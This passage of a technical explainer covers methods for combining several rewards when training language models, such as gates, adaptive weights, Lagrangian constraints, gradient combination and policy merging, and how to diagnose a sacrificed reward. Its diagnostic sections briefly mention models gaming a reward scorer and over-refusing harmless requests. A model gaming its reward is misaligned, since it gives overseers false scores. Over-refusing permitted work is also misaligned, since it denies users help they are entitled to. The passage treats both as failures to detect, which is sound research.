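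Each additional reward needs its own decision about whether to gate it. When Liu and colleagues trained the same model to write code, they gated the length reward on passing every test, but they did not gate the reward for running without errors, which a program can earn even if its output is wrong. On all four test sets, adding this ungated reward with GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors (from 36.2% to 28.0% on TACO, for example), but it also reduced the average share of tests passed, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, the average share of tests passed rose on three of the four sets, so the evidence that the ungated reward caused a sacrifice is weak.

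### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues propose two ways to adapt a weighted sum during training, which they tested mainly on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The method based on hypervolume leaves the weights alone. After each training step, it tests the model on a validation set and calculates how much the new scores enlarge the area covered by the best results so far. It then multiplies the next step's total rewards by

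$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

where $\Delta HV$ is the increase in hypervolume. The factor ranges from 0.5, when there is no improvement, to almost 2.

This factor is the same for every reply in a group, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation should cancel it. The GRPO results fit that prediction. Under one set of weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and replies became shorter. Under another, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%, and under a third, replies became longer. These differences may just be variation between training runs. In algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, the factor changes the size of each update but not the trade-off between the rewards.

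The gradient-based method does change the weights. A reward's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that reward fastest. If $g_i$ is the gradient for reward $i$, the method multiplies that reward's weight by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\mu}\; g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k\right)$$

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ set how fast the weights move. The dot product is large when a reward still has a steep gradient and when improving it would also help the others. In the experiments, the weight on conciseness fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

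With GRPO, this method averaged 83.6% accuracy, 650 tokens per reply and 98.0% for clarity. Models trained with fixed weights were about as accurate but used 831 to 861 tokens. However, these runs had no KL penalty and almost no limit on update size, as the method's mathematics requires. In the paper's other experiment, which used more ordinary settings, one set of fixed weights gave 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and 97.0% for clarity. The new method's advantage over fixed weights may therefore depend on training conditions that suit it.

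The formula can also make a sacrifice worse. For example, a model with two parameters might have a gradient of (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, which add up to (3, 2). The dot product with this sum is 14 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, so the method moves weight from safety to helpfulness, even though a step along the sum would already make the model less safe. A rule that gives more weight to whichever reward is lagging, like the one Yuan, Fan and colleagues used to protect accuracy, would avoid this problem.

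### Training on the hardest preferences

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model to follow whatever weights appear in its prompt. If the prompt asks for 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, the rewards for each are summed with those weights. During training, a second algorithm, the adversary, draws the weights from a probability distribution. It gradually shifts that distribution towards the weights for which the current model earns the lowest total reward.

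Choosing the practice weights adversarially avoids having to fix their distribution in advance, which is difficult because the best distribution can depend on the pair of rewards. Of three fixed distributions tested, the one concentrated on nearly equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. The adversarial version matched or beat all three on both pairs. It took 8.95 GPU hours to train, compared with a total of 101.94 for 11 separate models, one per weight setting.

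Lee and colleagues also give an example of a plain weighted sum producing a compromise in a single reply. When asked which animals one could hunt for fun, the model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness and refused to answer if it was all on harmlessness. With equal weights, it listed animals and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. One example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a weighted sum doesn't have to produce an extreme reply.

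The adversary is meant to make the model respond well to many different weights. It doesn't determine which weights are right for a user, and it can't make a reply score highest on the weighted sum if no choice of weights would.

### Constraints and the Lagrangian method

Developers often find it easier to state a minimum than a weight. For example, they might want the most helpful policy whose average safety score is at least 0.8. Write $H(\pi)$ and $S(\pi)$ for the average helpfulness and safety of a policy $\pi$. The problem is then

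$$\max_\pi H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(\pi) \ge 0.8$$

The *Lagrangian method* turns this into a weighted sum by introducing a multiplier, $\lambda$, which can't be negative:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = H(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(S(\pi) - 0.8\big)$$

Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep $\lambda$ fixed and train the policy on the reward $h + \lambda s$, where $h$ and $s$ are a reply's scores. The constant $-0.8\lambda$ doesn't affect which policy is best.
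2. Measure average safety. Raise $\lambda$ if it is below 0.8 and lower $\lambda$ if it is above, but never below zero.

The multiplier is a weight on safety that training adjusts until the policy meets the threshold. Suppose the front of average rewards is the quarter circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, with helpfulness as $x$ and safety as $y$, and the safety threshold is 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy is at (0.71, 0.71), which isn't safe enough, so training raises $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, the best policy is at (0.45, 0.89), which is safer than necessary, so training lowers $\lambda$. $\lambda$ settles at 4/3, where the best policy is at (0.6, 0.8).

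This works because the front of averages can't curve inward, so every point on it is best for some weights. If the policy had to choose a single reply from the inward-curving front $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y} = 1$, it would choose (1, 0) when $\lambda$ was below 1 and (0, 1) when $\lambda$ was above 1. No multiplier would give a safety score of 0.8, and training would keep jumping between these two points.

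A constraint can also select one policy when fixed weights leave several tied. Suppose the only useful replies are A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). At $\lambda = 1$, all mixtures of the two are equally good, but only a policy that gives B 80% of the time meets the threshold exactly. Without a KL penalty, the policy may still oscillate around that mixture. With a penalty of β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, each $\lambda$ has a unique best policy, and the one at $\lambda = 1 + 0.1\ln 4 \approx 1.14$ gives B 80% of the time.

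This policy satisfies the constraint even though one reply in five has a safety score of zero. To limit bad replies directly, the developer can score each reply as safe or unsafe and require, say, 99% to be safe. Even then, the unsafe 1% could all answer the same kind of question, so a rare but dangerous topic may need its own constraint.

### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of this method with language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains one model to score a reply's helpfulness and another to score its harm, and adjusts a multiplier on the harm score while training the policy.

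*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with others on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores below come from the reward models used in training, and higher is better for both qualities.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
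| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Safe RLHF made the model more helpful but no safer. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model was already close to meeting the safety constraint, so the multiplier fell quickly. In that case the method worked as designed, since a constraint provides no reason to exceed the threshold. The remedy would be a stricter threshold, which the comparison didn't include.

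The same results show that a model can meet a harm limit on average and still give many harmful replies. Li and colleagues define the constraint so that no reply may have a harm score above zero, but a single multiplier shared by all replies can enforce that limit only on the average. The average harm score was below zero both before and after training, yet almost a third of the replies were still harmful.

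If a threshold is set too high for any policy to reach, the multiplier keeps growing until helpfulness hardly matters. Li and colleagues also describe Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than ordinary training, because the policy has to learn while its reward is changing.

### Combining gradients instead of rewards

MGDA and GAPO, the last two methods in the table, calculate a separate gradient for each reward and look for an update that improves all of them. In the example with two parameters, a step along the summed gradient (3, 2) would raise helpfulness but lower safety. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm, instead considers every weighted average of the gradients and picks the shortest. Here that is

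$$0.2 \times (4, 1) + 0.8 \times (-1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Its dot product with each gradient is 1, so a small step in this direction raises helpfulness and safety by the same amount. If the shortest average has length zero, no small step can improve every reward, and the method stops.

Equal progress isn't always desirable, because one reward may already be high while another is still low. Li and colleagues' method, GAPO, therefore divides each gradient by its length (or by the square of its length) before looking for the shortest average. In the example, dividing by length makes helpfulness rise 2.9 times as fast as safety, in proportion to the lengths of the original gradients, but both still rise.

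For two rewards, that version of GAPO is an equal sum of the two rescaled gradients, so it is a weighted sum whose weights change at every step. It had the best balance in the table, though the table doesn't include an ordinary weighted sum. In a separate comparison, a variant of GAPO that lets users set weights did better than weighted sums when the weights were fairly even, and slightly worse when they strongly favoured one reward. Li and colleagues tested only one language model and, to save memory, calculated the gradients for only its last layer.

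*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that avoids most of the computation needed for separate gradients. PAMA replaces negative advantages with zero, then chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. Because no advantage is then negative, the smallest weighted average is the lowest advantage. A reply with advantages of 2 and 0.3 would therefore get 0.3, and one with advantages of 2 and −0.5 would get zero. On this reading, PAMA amounts to a balanced reward, because it reinforces only replies that are better than expected on every reward.

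He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to write replies that were both funny and long. A weighted sum of the two rewards increased length but did little for humour, whereas PAMA, a different way of combining them, increased both. This looks like an implicit sacrifice that PAMA avoided, but the model is small and old, and few developers would want replies to be as long as possible.

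Both papers prove that their methods approach a point from which no small change improves every reward. Such a point can still involve a sacrifice, because it can be a corner solution. For example, a model that refuses every request may be perfectly safe, so it can't become more helpful without becoming at least slightly less safe. A method that only makes changes that improve every reward would leave that model as it is.

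### Training separate policies and merging them

Another option is to let each reward train its own policy. Rewarded Soups, the 2023 method that averages the parameters of such policies, did much worse than separate training runs in the summarisation experiment by Jiang and colleagues. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, show that it is closely related to a weighted sum. Suppose several copies of a model with parameters $\theta$ each take one training step of size $\eta$, and the developer then averages them with weights $w_i$ that add up to 1:

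$$\sum_i w_i\,(\theta + \eta\, g_i) = \theta + \eta \sum_i w_i\, g_i$$

When copies of a model are each trained on a different reward, merging them after every step is the same as training on the weighted sum. Merging them once at the end is Rewarded Soups. Ghari and colleagues propose merging every few steps and then continuing to train each copy from the merged model.

They tested this on three tasks, each with three equally weighted rewards. Evenness here is a sample's average reward divided by the standard deviation of its three rewards, so a higher figure means more balanced scores.

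| Task | Measure | Weighted sum | Rewarded Soups | Repeated merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | Average score | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Molecules | Evenness | 4.19 | 4.27 | 3.59 |
| DNA sequences | Average score | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| DNA sequences | Evenness | 3.14 | 3.82 | 3.83 |
| Summaries | Average score | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Summaries | Evenness | 4.55 | 4.59 | 4.91 |

Repeated merging had the highest average each time, but for molecules it also had the least even scores. For DNA sequences, its weakest reward stayed low. Activity in one cell line averaged 0.30, compared with 0.74 in each of the other two. Rewarded Soups reached 0.31 in that cell line, and the weighted sum reached 0.27. For summaries, the merging methods had an extra advantage because the researchers tried seven sets of merging weights and kept the best.

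Liang and colleagues' method, PRISM, combines policies during text generation. It trains one policy for each reward and another that imitates failures. All of them share one network, and a short learned prefix selects which policy the network follows. To choose each token, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the reward policies' scores for every possible next token, with weights $\alpha_k$, and subtracts $\gamma$ times the failure policy's scores. These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so adding them multiplies the probabilities.

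The derivation starts from a weighted sum of rewards, although the paper's title advises against mixing them. The best policy under a KL penalty has the reward in an exponent, so multiplying the policies' probabilities adds their rewards. If each policy is optimal for its own reward and the $\alpha_k$ add up to 1, the combined policy is the same one that optimising the weighted sum under a KL penalty would produce. Without the failure policy, PRISM therefore has the same objective as the weighted sum, and any difference comes from how the model learns and from combining the policies one token at a time. The failure policy changes the objective because it is trained on a geometric mean of the normalised and transformed rewards. It learns to produce replies that do badly on at least one reward, and PRISM makes those replies less likely.

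PRISM's benefit varied with the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B never used the required format before training. After training with PRISM, it gave correct answers in the right format 28.4% of the time on the science test GPQA, compared with 9.6% for the best alternative. Most of that gain came from learning the format, since accuracy regardless of format was 33.0%, compared with 30.8%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct already used the format almost half the time before training. With PRISM, it gave correct answers in the right format 28.6% of the time, only about one percentage point more than with a plain sum of rewards.

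In tool calling, removing the failure policy lowered accuracy on the standard measure only slightly, from 53.5% to 52.8%. A more practical advantage is that users can change the weights without retraining. Correctness, format and reasoning length each had their highest result when given the largest weight. But every policy has to run for every token, so three rewards require about four times as much computation as a single policy.

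### What the designer has to supply

The methods require different decisions at different times. A threshold is often easier to justify than a weight because it is in the reward's own units. A developer can defend a rule that at most 1% of replies may be unsafe, but would struggle to explain why safety should have a weight of 1.33.

| Method | What the designer supplies | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
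| Fixed weights | A weight for each reward | A training run for each setting tried |
| Gate | An order of priority and a pass mark | Little, if the pass mark is easy to check |
| Gradient-based weights | Starting weights and a speed of change | A gradient for each reward |
| Adversarial weights | Limits on the practice weights; users choose weights later | Extra replies for the adversary to score |
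| Lagrangian constraint | One reward to maximise and thresholds for the rest | Adjusting the multiplier during training |
| GAPO | No weights, or optional user weights | A gradient for each reward |
| PAMA | No weights | Very little |
| Rewarded Soups | Merging weights, after training | A training run for each reward |
| PRISM | Mixing weights, adjustable after training | Several policies running for every token |

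Methods that need no weights still set the trade-off between rewards for the designer. MGDA makes equal progress on every reward, and PAMA follows the weakest one. Both give a minor style preference the same importance as a safety requirement, unless the designer changes how the rewards are scored.

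## How can one tell whether a weighted sum is good enough?

A weighted sum is good enough if the developer would accept the replies with the highest totals. Developers can check this by measuring the share of replies that meet every requirement, since a rising average total can't establish it. Plotting replies sampled before training can also give early warning of a problem. Developers should run these tests before replacing the sum, because well-tuned sums have often matched more complicated methods.

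### The case for adding

A weighted sum needs only its weights, while the soft minimum also needs a value of $k$, and in the medical experiments the final score depended heavily on that choice. A sum is also the right formula when the components are exchangeable. Suppose one component measures tokens saved in a model's reasoning, another measures tokens saved in its answer, and every token costs the same to generate. Saving ten tokens on one then exactly offsets using ten extra on the other. A minimum or a product would favour an even split between the two, which has no benefit here.

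*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that many methods presented as constrained optimisation or population search still rely on weighted sums, some with changing weights. Shen and colleagues likewise describe multi-objective training of language models as composing a calibrated weighted sum, and note that every version has to stop any one component from dominating. One of their examples is the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, whose length reward had an explicit weight.

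Researchers have argued about the same choice in *multi-task learning*, where one network learns several tasks. They usually train the network to minimise a weighted sum of the tasks' losses (measures of error), but specialised methods such as MGDA combine the tasks' gradients in other ways. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that no specialised method consistently beat an unweighted sum on image tasks or in reinforcement learning with simulated robots. On 50 robot tasks, a run with the sum took about 15 hours, while three of the specialised methods took more than a week. Kurin and colleagues believe an earlier study found the sum much weaker on these tasks because that study didn't normalise the rewards.

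Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into two languages and varied the weights. The specialised methods produced results on the same front as the weighted sums, and in most runs the weights they adjust during training barely changed. Careless tuning could easily have hidden this, because trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. The ranking of the specialised methods also depended on how much each language counted in the final score.

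These results support using weighted sums to reach good averages. They are weaker evidence about single replies, because each English sentence in the translation experiment had one target language, so no single translation could trade Chinese quality for French quality.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, 2023) proved that weighted sums can miss balanced solutions when a network is too small to do every task well. They trained a linear network with a single hidden unit to predict three torques in a robotics dataset, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the Pareto front, while the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) found one in the middle. If the network is wide enough, it can reach the optimum on every task at once, so any task weights work.

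Their remedy is to choose at random between two networks. A language model that samples its replies can already mix in much the same way. The proofs also cover only linear networks of two extreme widths, so they don't contradict the translation results.

### Sums against other methods in language-model training

Lu and Jiang have run the broadest comparison for language models, covering nine existing methods and their own, COVER. COVER raises a component's weight when that component's covariance with the update falls below a target. One test used IFEval, a set of prompts with instructions that a program can check. The "helpfulness" reward simply counted words, up to 150, and the conciseness reward went to replies shorter than the run's own average so far. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three seeds:

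| Method | Helpfulness (word count) | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Gradient-based weights | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| COVER | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| PAMA | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The differences between the first three are too small to matter. Smooth Tchebycheff, which concentrates on the component furthest from its ideal value, produced one-token replies, so a formula designed for balance can also fail badly. PAMA produced replies of the maximum length. When introducing PAMA, He and Maghsudi had argued that simple sums neglect some objectives, but Lu and colleagues had already questioned whether its results would carry over to harder tasks.

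The sum did worse in mathematics. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, it was the only method that learned the task and then sacrificed accuracy, which fell 20 percentage points from its peak. Under GRPO, the same model kept its accuracy with the plain sum and matched COVER at 62%. On two small Qwen2.5 models, nearly every method lost accuracy, so replacing the sum wouldn't have been enough to prevent the loss.

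COVER's best setting raised final accuracy on one of those models from 36% to 44%, but by then accuracy had 74% of the total weight and conciseness had dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. The natural baseline for comparison would be a fixed sum with about that weight on accuracy.

### Average scores and joint success

Suppose two policies each answer the same five medical questions, and a reply is acceptable only if it scores at least 0.6 on both helpfulness and safety. The ten replies score as follows, with helpfulness first:

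| Question | Policy A | Acceptable? | Policy B | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | No | (0.7, 0.6) | Yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 1.0) | No | (0.6, 0.7) | Yes |
| 3 | (1.0, 0.4) | No | (0.7, 0.7) | Yes |
| 4 | (0.4, 1.0) | No | (0.6, 0.6) | Yes |
| 5 | (0.9, 0.8) | Yes | (0.9, 0.3) | No |
| Average or total | (0.76, 0.74) | 1 of 5 | (0.70, 0.58) | 4 of 5 |

Policy A has the higher average on both components, so it would look better even if each component were charted separately, but Policy B gives four times as many acceptable replies.

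Separate pass rates aren't enough either, because they don't determine how many replies pass every requirement. If shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the replies pass the two requirements, the share that passes both can be anywhere from $\max(0,\,p_1+p_2-1)$ to $\min(p_1,p_2)$. Policy A passes each requirement 60% of the time, so its joint rate could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, and it is in fact 20%. With five requirements that each have a 95% pass rate, the joint rate could be as low as 75%.

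The joint rate depends on the pass marks, so the developer should set them before looking at the results. With a mark of 0.4, Policy A would pass every time and Policy B would still fail once. For components that are exchangeable, such as the two token counts, separate pass marks serve no purpose and the average is the better measure.

### What to look for in the training logs

A reward can finish higher than it started and still have been sacrificed. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base rose from 2% to 36% accuracy in mathematics under the plain sum, but it had peaked at about 50%, and training on accuracy alone finished at 54%. The accuracy-only run also fell from its peak, but by six percentage points rather than 14, so instability in training explains only part of the decline under the sum. Training on conciseness alone produced two-token replies and no correct answers,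 which shows that this reward favours very short replies even when they are wrong.

Lu and Jiang count a component as sacrificed if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than its usual fluctuation, while another component improves. By this definition, accuracy was sacrificed in 19 of 30 mathematics runs. The definition uses averages, so it should also be applied to the joint success rate.

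The spread of each component within groups of replies shows which one has the most influence on the updates. If a component doesn't vary, its average shows whether every reply has earned it or none has. Correlations between components show whether there is much of a trade-off. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) suggests checking these correlations first, since highly correlated objectives may not need special treatment.

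A component's covariance with the total reward predicts whether a small update will raise or lower that component, but it doesn't reliably predict declines over a whole run. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance on about 42% of prompts and did decline slightly. In a summarisation test, however, the reward for covering the reference summary's content had a negative covariance on only 2% of prompts, yet it fell from 0.24 to 0.05 as summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Lu and Jiang explain that the rule describes a single update. It also treats each prompt separately, so it could miss a tendency to write short summaries that spreads from one prompt to others through the shared parameters.

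A small covariance can also be harmless. On grade-school mathematics, the covariance shrank once accuracy had levelled off near 90%, and COVER kept raising the weight on accuracy even though nothing was wrong.

All these measures depend on accurate scores. In Lu and Jiang's safety test, the harmlessness score stayed at 0.999 because the classifier measured toxic language rather than help with dangerous requests. At least one measure should therefore use scores that weren't used in training, such as human ratings or scores from separate reward models like those Lee and colleagues kept for evaluation.

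### Hypervolume

Hypervolume, which barely reflected the missing compromises in Deep Sea Treasure, depends on a reference point with poor scores. With two components, the researcher draws a rectangle from that point to each policy's average scores and measures the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. With three components, the researcher measures a volume instead.

Suppose one method produces two policies, at (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and another produces a single policy at (0.65, 0.65). With a reference point of (0, 0), the two lopsided policies cover

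$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.9 - 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45$$

and the balanced one covers $0.65^2 \approx 0.42$. Moving the reference point to (0.2, 0.2) changes the areas to 0.13 and 0.20, which reverses the ranking.

*APEX* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses three different reference points and acknowledges that the choice affects the interpretation. Lee and colleagues set their reference point slightly below the lowest score of any method in the comparison, so adding one very bad method could change every other method's hypervolume.

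As *UniARM* (2026) explains, hypervolume increases with both closeness to the front and coverage of it, so the number alone doesn't show which has improved. Hypervolume also describes a set of policies, while a user gets one reply from one policy. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) notes that an agent can get a high hypervolume while being near the front only some of the time. Averaging scores over replies adds to the problem. A policy that alternates between replies scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages (0.5, 0.5) and covers 0.25, while one whose replies all score (0.4, 0.4) covers 0.16.

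Counting failures separately helps. *ParetoHqD* (2025), for example, reports both a model's hypervolume and how often its language collapses. Ranking the systems under several formulas is another safeguard. *MoMHa* (2026), which optimises the software around a language model, did this with weighted sums, products and a count of Pareto dominance. Its method always came first on synthetic tasks and never came below third on real-world ones.

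### A check before training

The geometry of weighted sums suggests a cheap test that needs no training. It follows from the argument about single replies, and is not an established method:

1. Sample many replies to each of a set of prompts from the starting model.
2. Score them exactly as training would, including any rescaling, and plot the components against each other.
3. Mark the replies that meet every requirement, and see whether they lie above or below the line joining the two extremes.

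Call the extremes $(x_A, y_A)$ and $(x_B, y_B)$, where A is better on $x$ and B is better on $y$, and let $(x_C, y_C)$ be a compromise between them. C has a higher weighted sum than both extremes when

$$\frac{y_B - y_C}{x_C - x_B} \;<\; \frac{w_x}{w_y} \;<\; \frac{y_C - y_A}{x_A - x_C}$$

C beats B when the left-hand condition holds, and it beats A when the right-hand condition holds. Some weights satisfy both conditions if and only if C lies above the line.

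Suppose a full answer scores (1.0, 0.1) on helpfulness and safety, a refusal scores (0.1, 0.9), and a partial answer scores (0.5, 0.58). The partial answer has the highest weighted sum only if the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the safety weight is between 0.80 and 0.96, which means safety gets about 51% to 56% of the total weight. With equal weights, the full answer narrowly wins, but a slightly higher safety weight fixes that. If the partial answer scores only 0.4 on safety, the ratio would have to be both above 1.25 and below 0.60, so no weights can make it win.

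Since training uses the same weights for every prompt, the developer also has to check them across prompts. One way is to pick the sampled reply with the highest weighted sum for each prompt and count how many of these replies are acceptable. Suppose 80% of prompts have at least one acceptable reply in the sample. If the sum picks an acceptable reply for 75% of prompts, there's little reason to replace it. If no weights do better than 30%, but picking by the minimum or product of the rewards reaches 70%, the problem is probably the use of a sum.

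A sample can miss rare replies that training might make common. A reply with a probability of 1% is absent from about half of all samples of 64. Errors in the scores also distort the plot, because the most extreme of many noisy scores tend to be overestimates. This pushes the line outwards and makes good compromises look worse than they are. Scoring the extreme replies again with a different judge would help.

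Training can also produce replies well beyond anything in the sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, measured how safe Qwen3-4B was and how often it refused harmless requests:

| Version | Safe replies | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | 65.7% | 6.0% |
| Prompt with access to safety rules | 92.8% | 23.4% |
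| After fine-tuning and RL | 98.9% | 6.0% |

The first two rows suggest that greater safety requires many more refusals, yet the trained model avoided most of them. Its reward was largely a sum of safety and compliance, with extra penalties for errors such as invented rules. A sum can work well here because harmful and harmless requests call for different replies, so one policy can do well on both.

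The improvement is less complete than it looks from the averages. The trained model refused more often than under the default prompt on four of the five sets of harmless requests. The average refusal rate stayed level only because refusals fell sharply on the fifth set, which is closely related to the training data. The rewards and the grades also came from the same type of judge, Qwen3-Guard. Even so, on all five sets, the trained model refused less often than the version with access to the rules.

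### Diagnosing a collapse

Suppose a developer trains a medical model with equal weights on helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness rises from 0.53 to almost 1.0, while safety falls from 0.46 to about 0.1. Differences in scale or difficulty, gaming, or the geometry of the replies could each produce this result.

The developer goes back to the starting model and finds that 30% of its replies are full answers scoring (1.0, 0.1), 30% are refusals scoring (0.1, 0.9), and 40% are partial answers scoring (0.5, 0.4). Only the partial answers are acceptable. The evidence then looks like this:

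| Possible cause | Trace it would leave | What the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One component varies much more than the other within groups | Standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.31 |
| Difficulty | Few replies earn the lost component, and training on it alone is slow | 30% of starting replies score 0.9 for safety, and safety-only training succeeds quickly |
| Gaming | A score rises while outside ratings of the same quality fall | Reviewers agree that the full answers are helpful and unsafe |
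| Inward-curving set of replies | Acceptable replies lie below the line between the extremes | The partial answer is 0.14 below the line |

Safety has a correlation of −0.32 with the total at the start, so even the first update would tend to lower safety. That doesn't identify the cause, because a difference in scale can also make the correlation negative. Changing the reward is more informative. Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives totals of 3.18 for the full answer, 3.16 for the refusal and 2.71 for the partial answer, so the partial answer is still last. Raising the weight on safety doesn't change which reply scores highest until the weight passes 0.53, when the refusal replaces the full answer. Using the geometric mean instead puts the partial answer first, with 0.45 against 0.32 for the full answer and 0.30 for the refusal.

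If differences in reward scale had been the cause, normalisation would have restored safety. If safe replies had been too rare, the developer could have fine-tuned the model on examples of them before RL. If the model had been gaming the scorer, the developer would have needed a better scorer, since a balanced formula would still reward a falsely high score.

Real cases can have more than one cause, as in the Japanese translation experiment, where both scale and gaming contributed. A developer who normalises the rewards and repairs the scorer in the same run won't learn which change helped, so it's better to test them separately.
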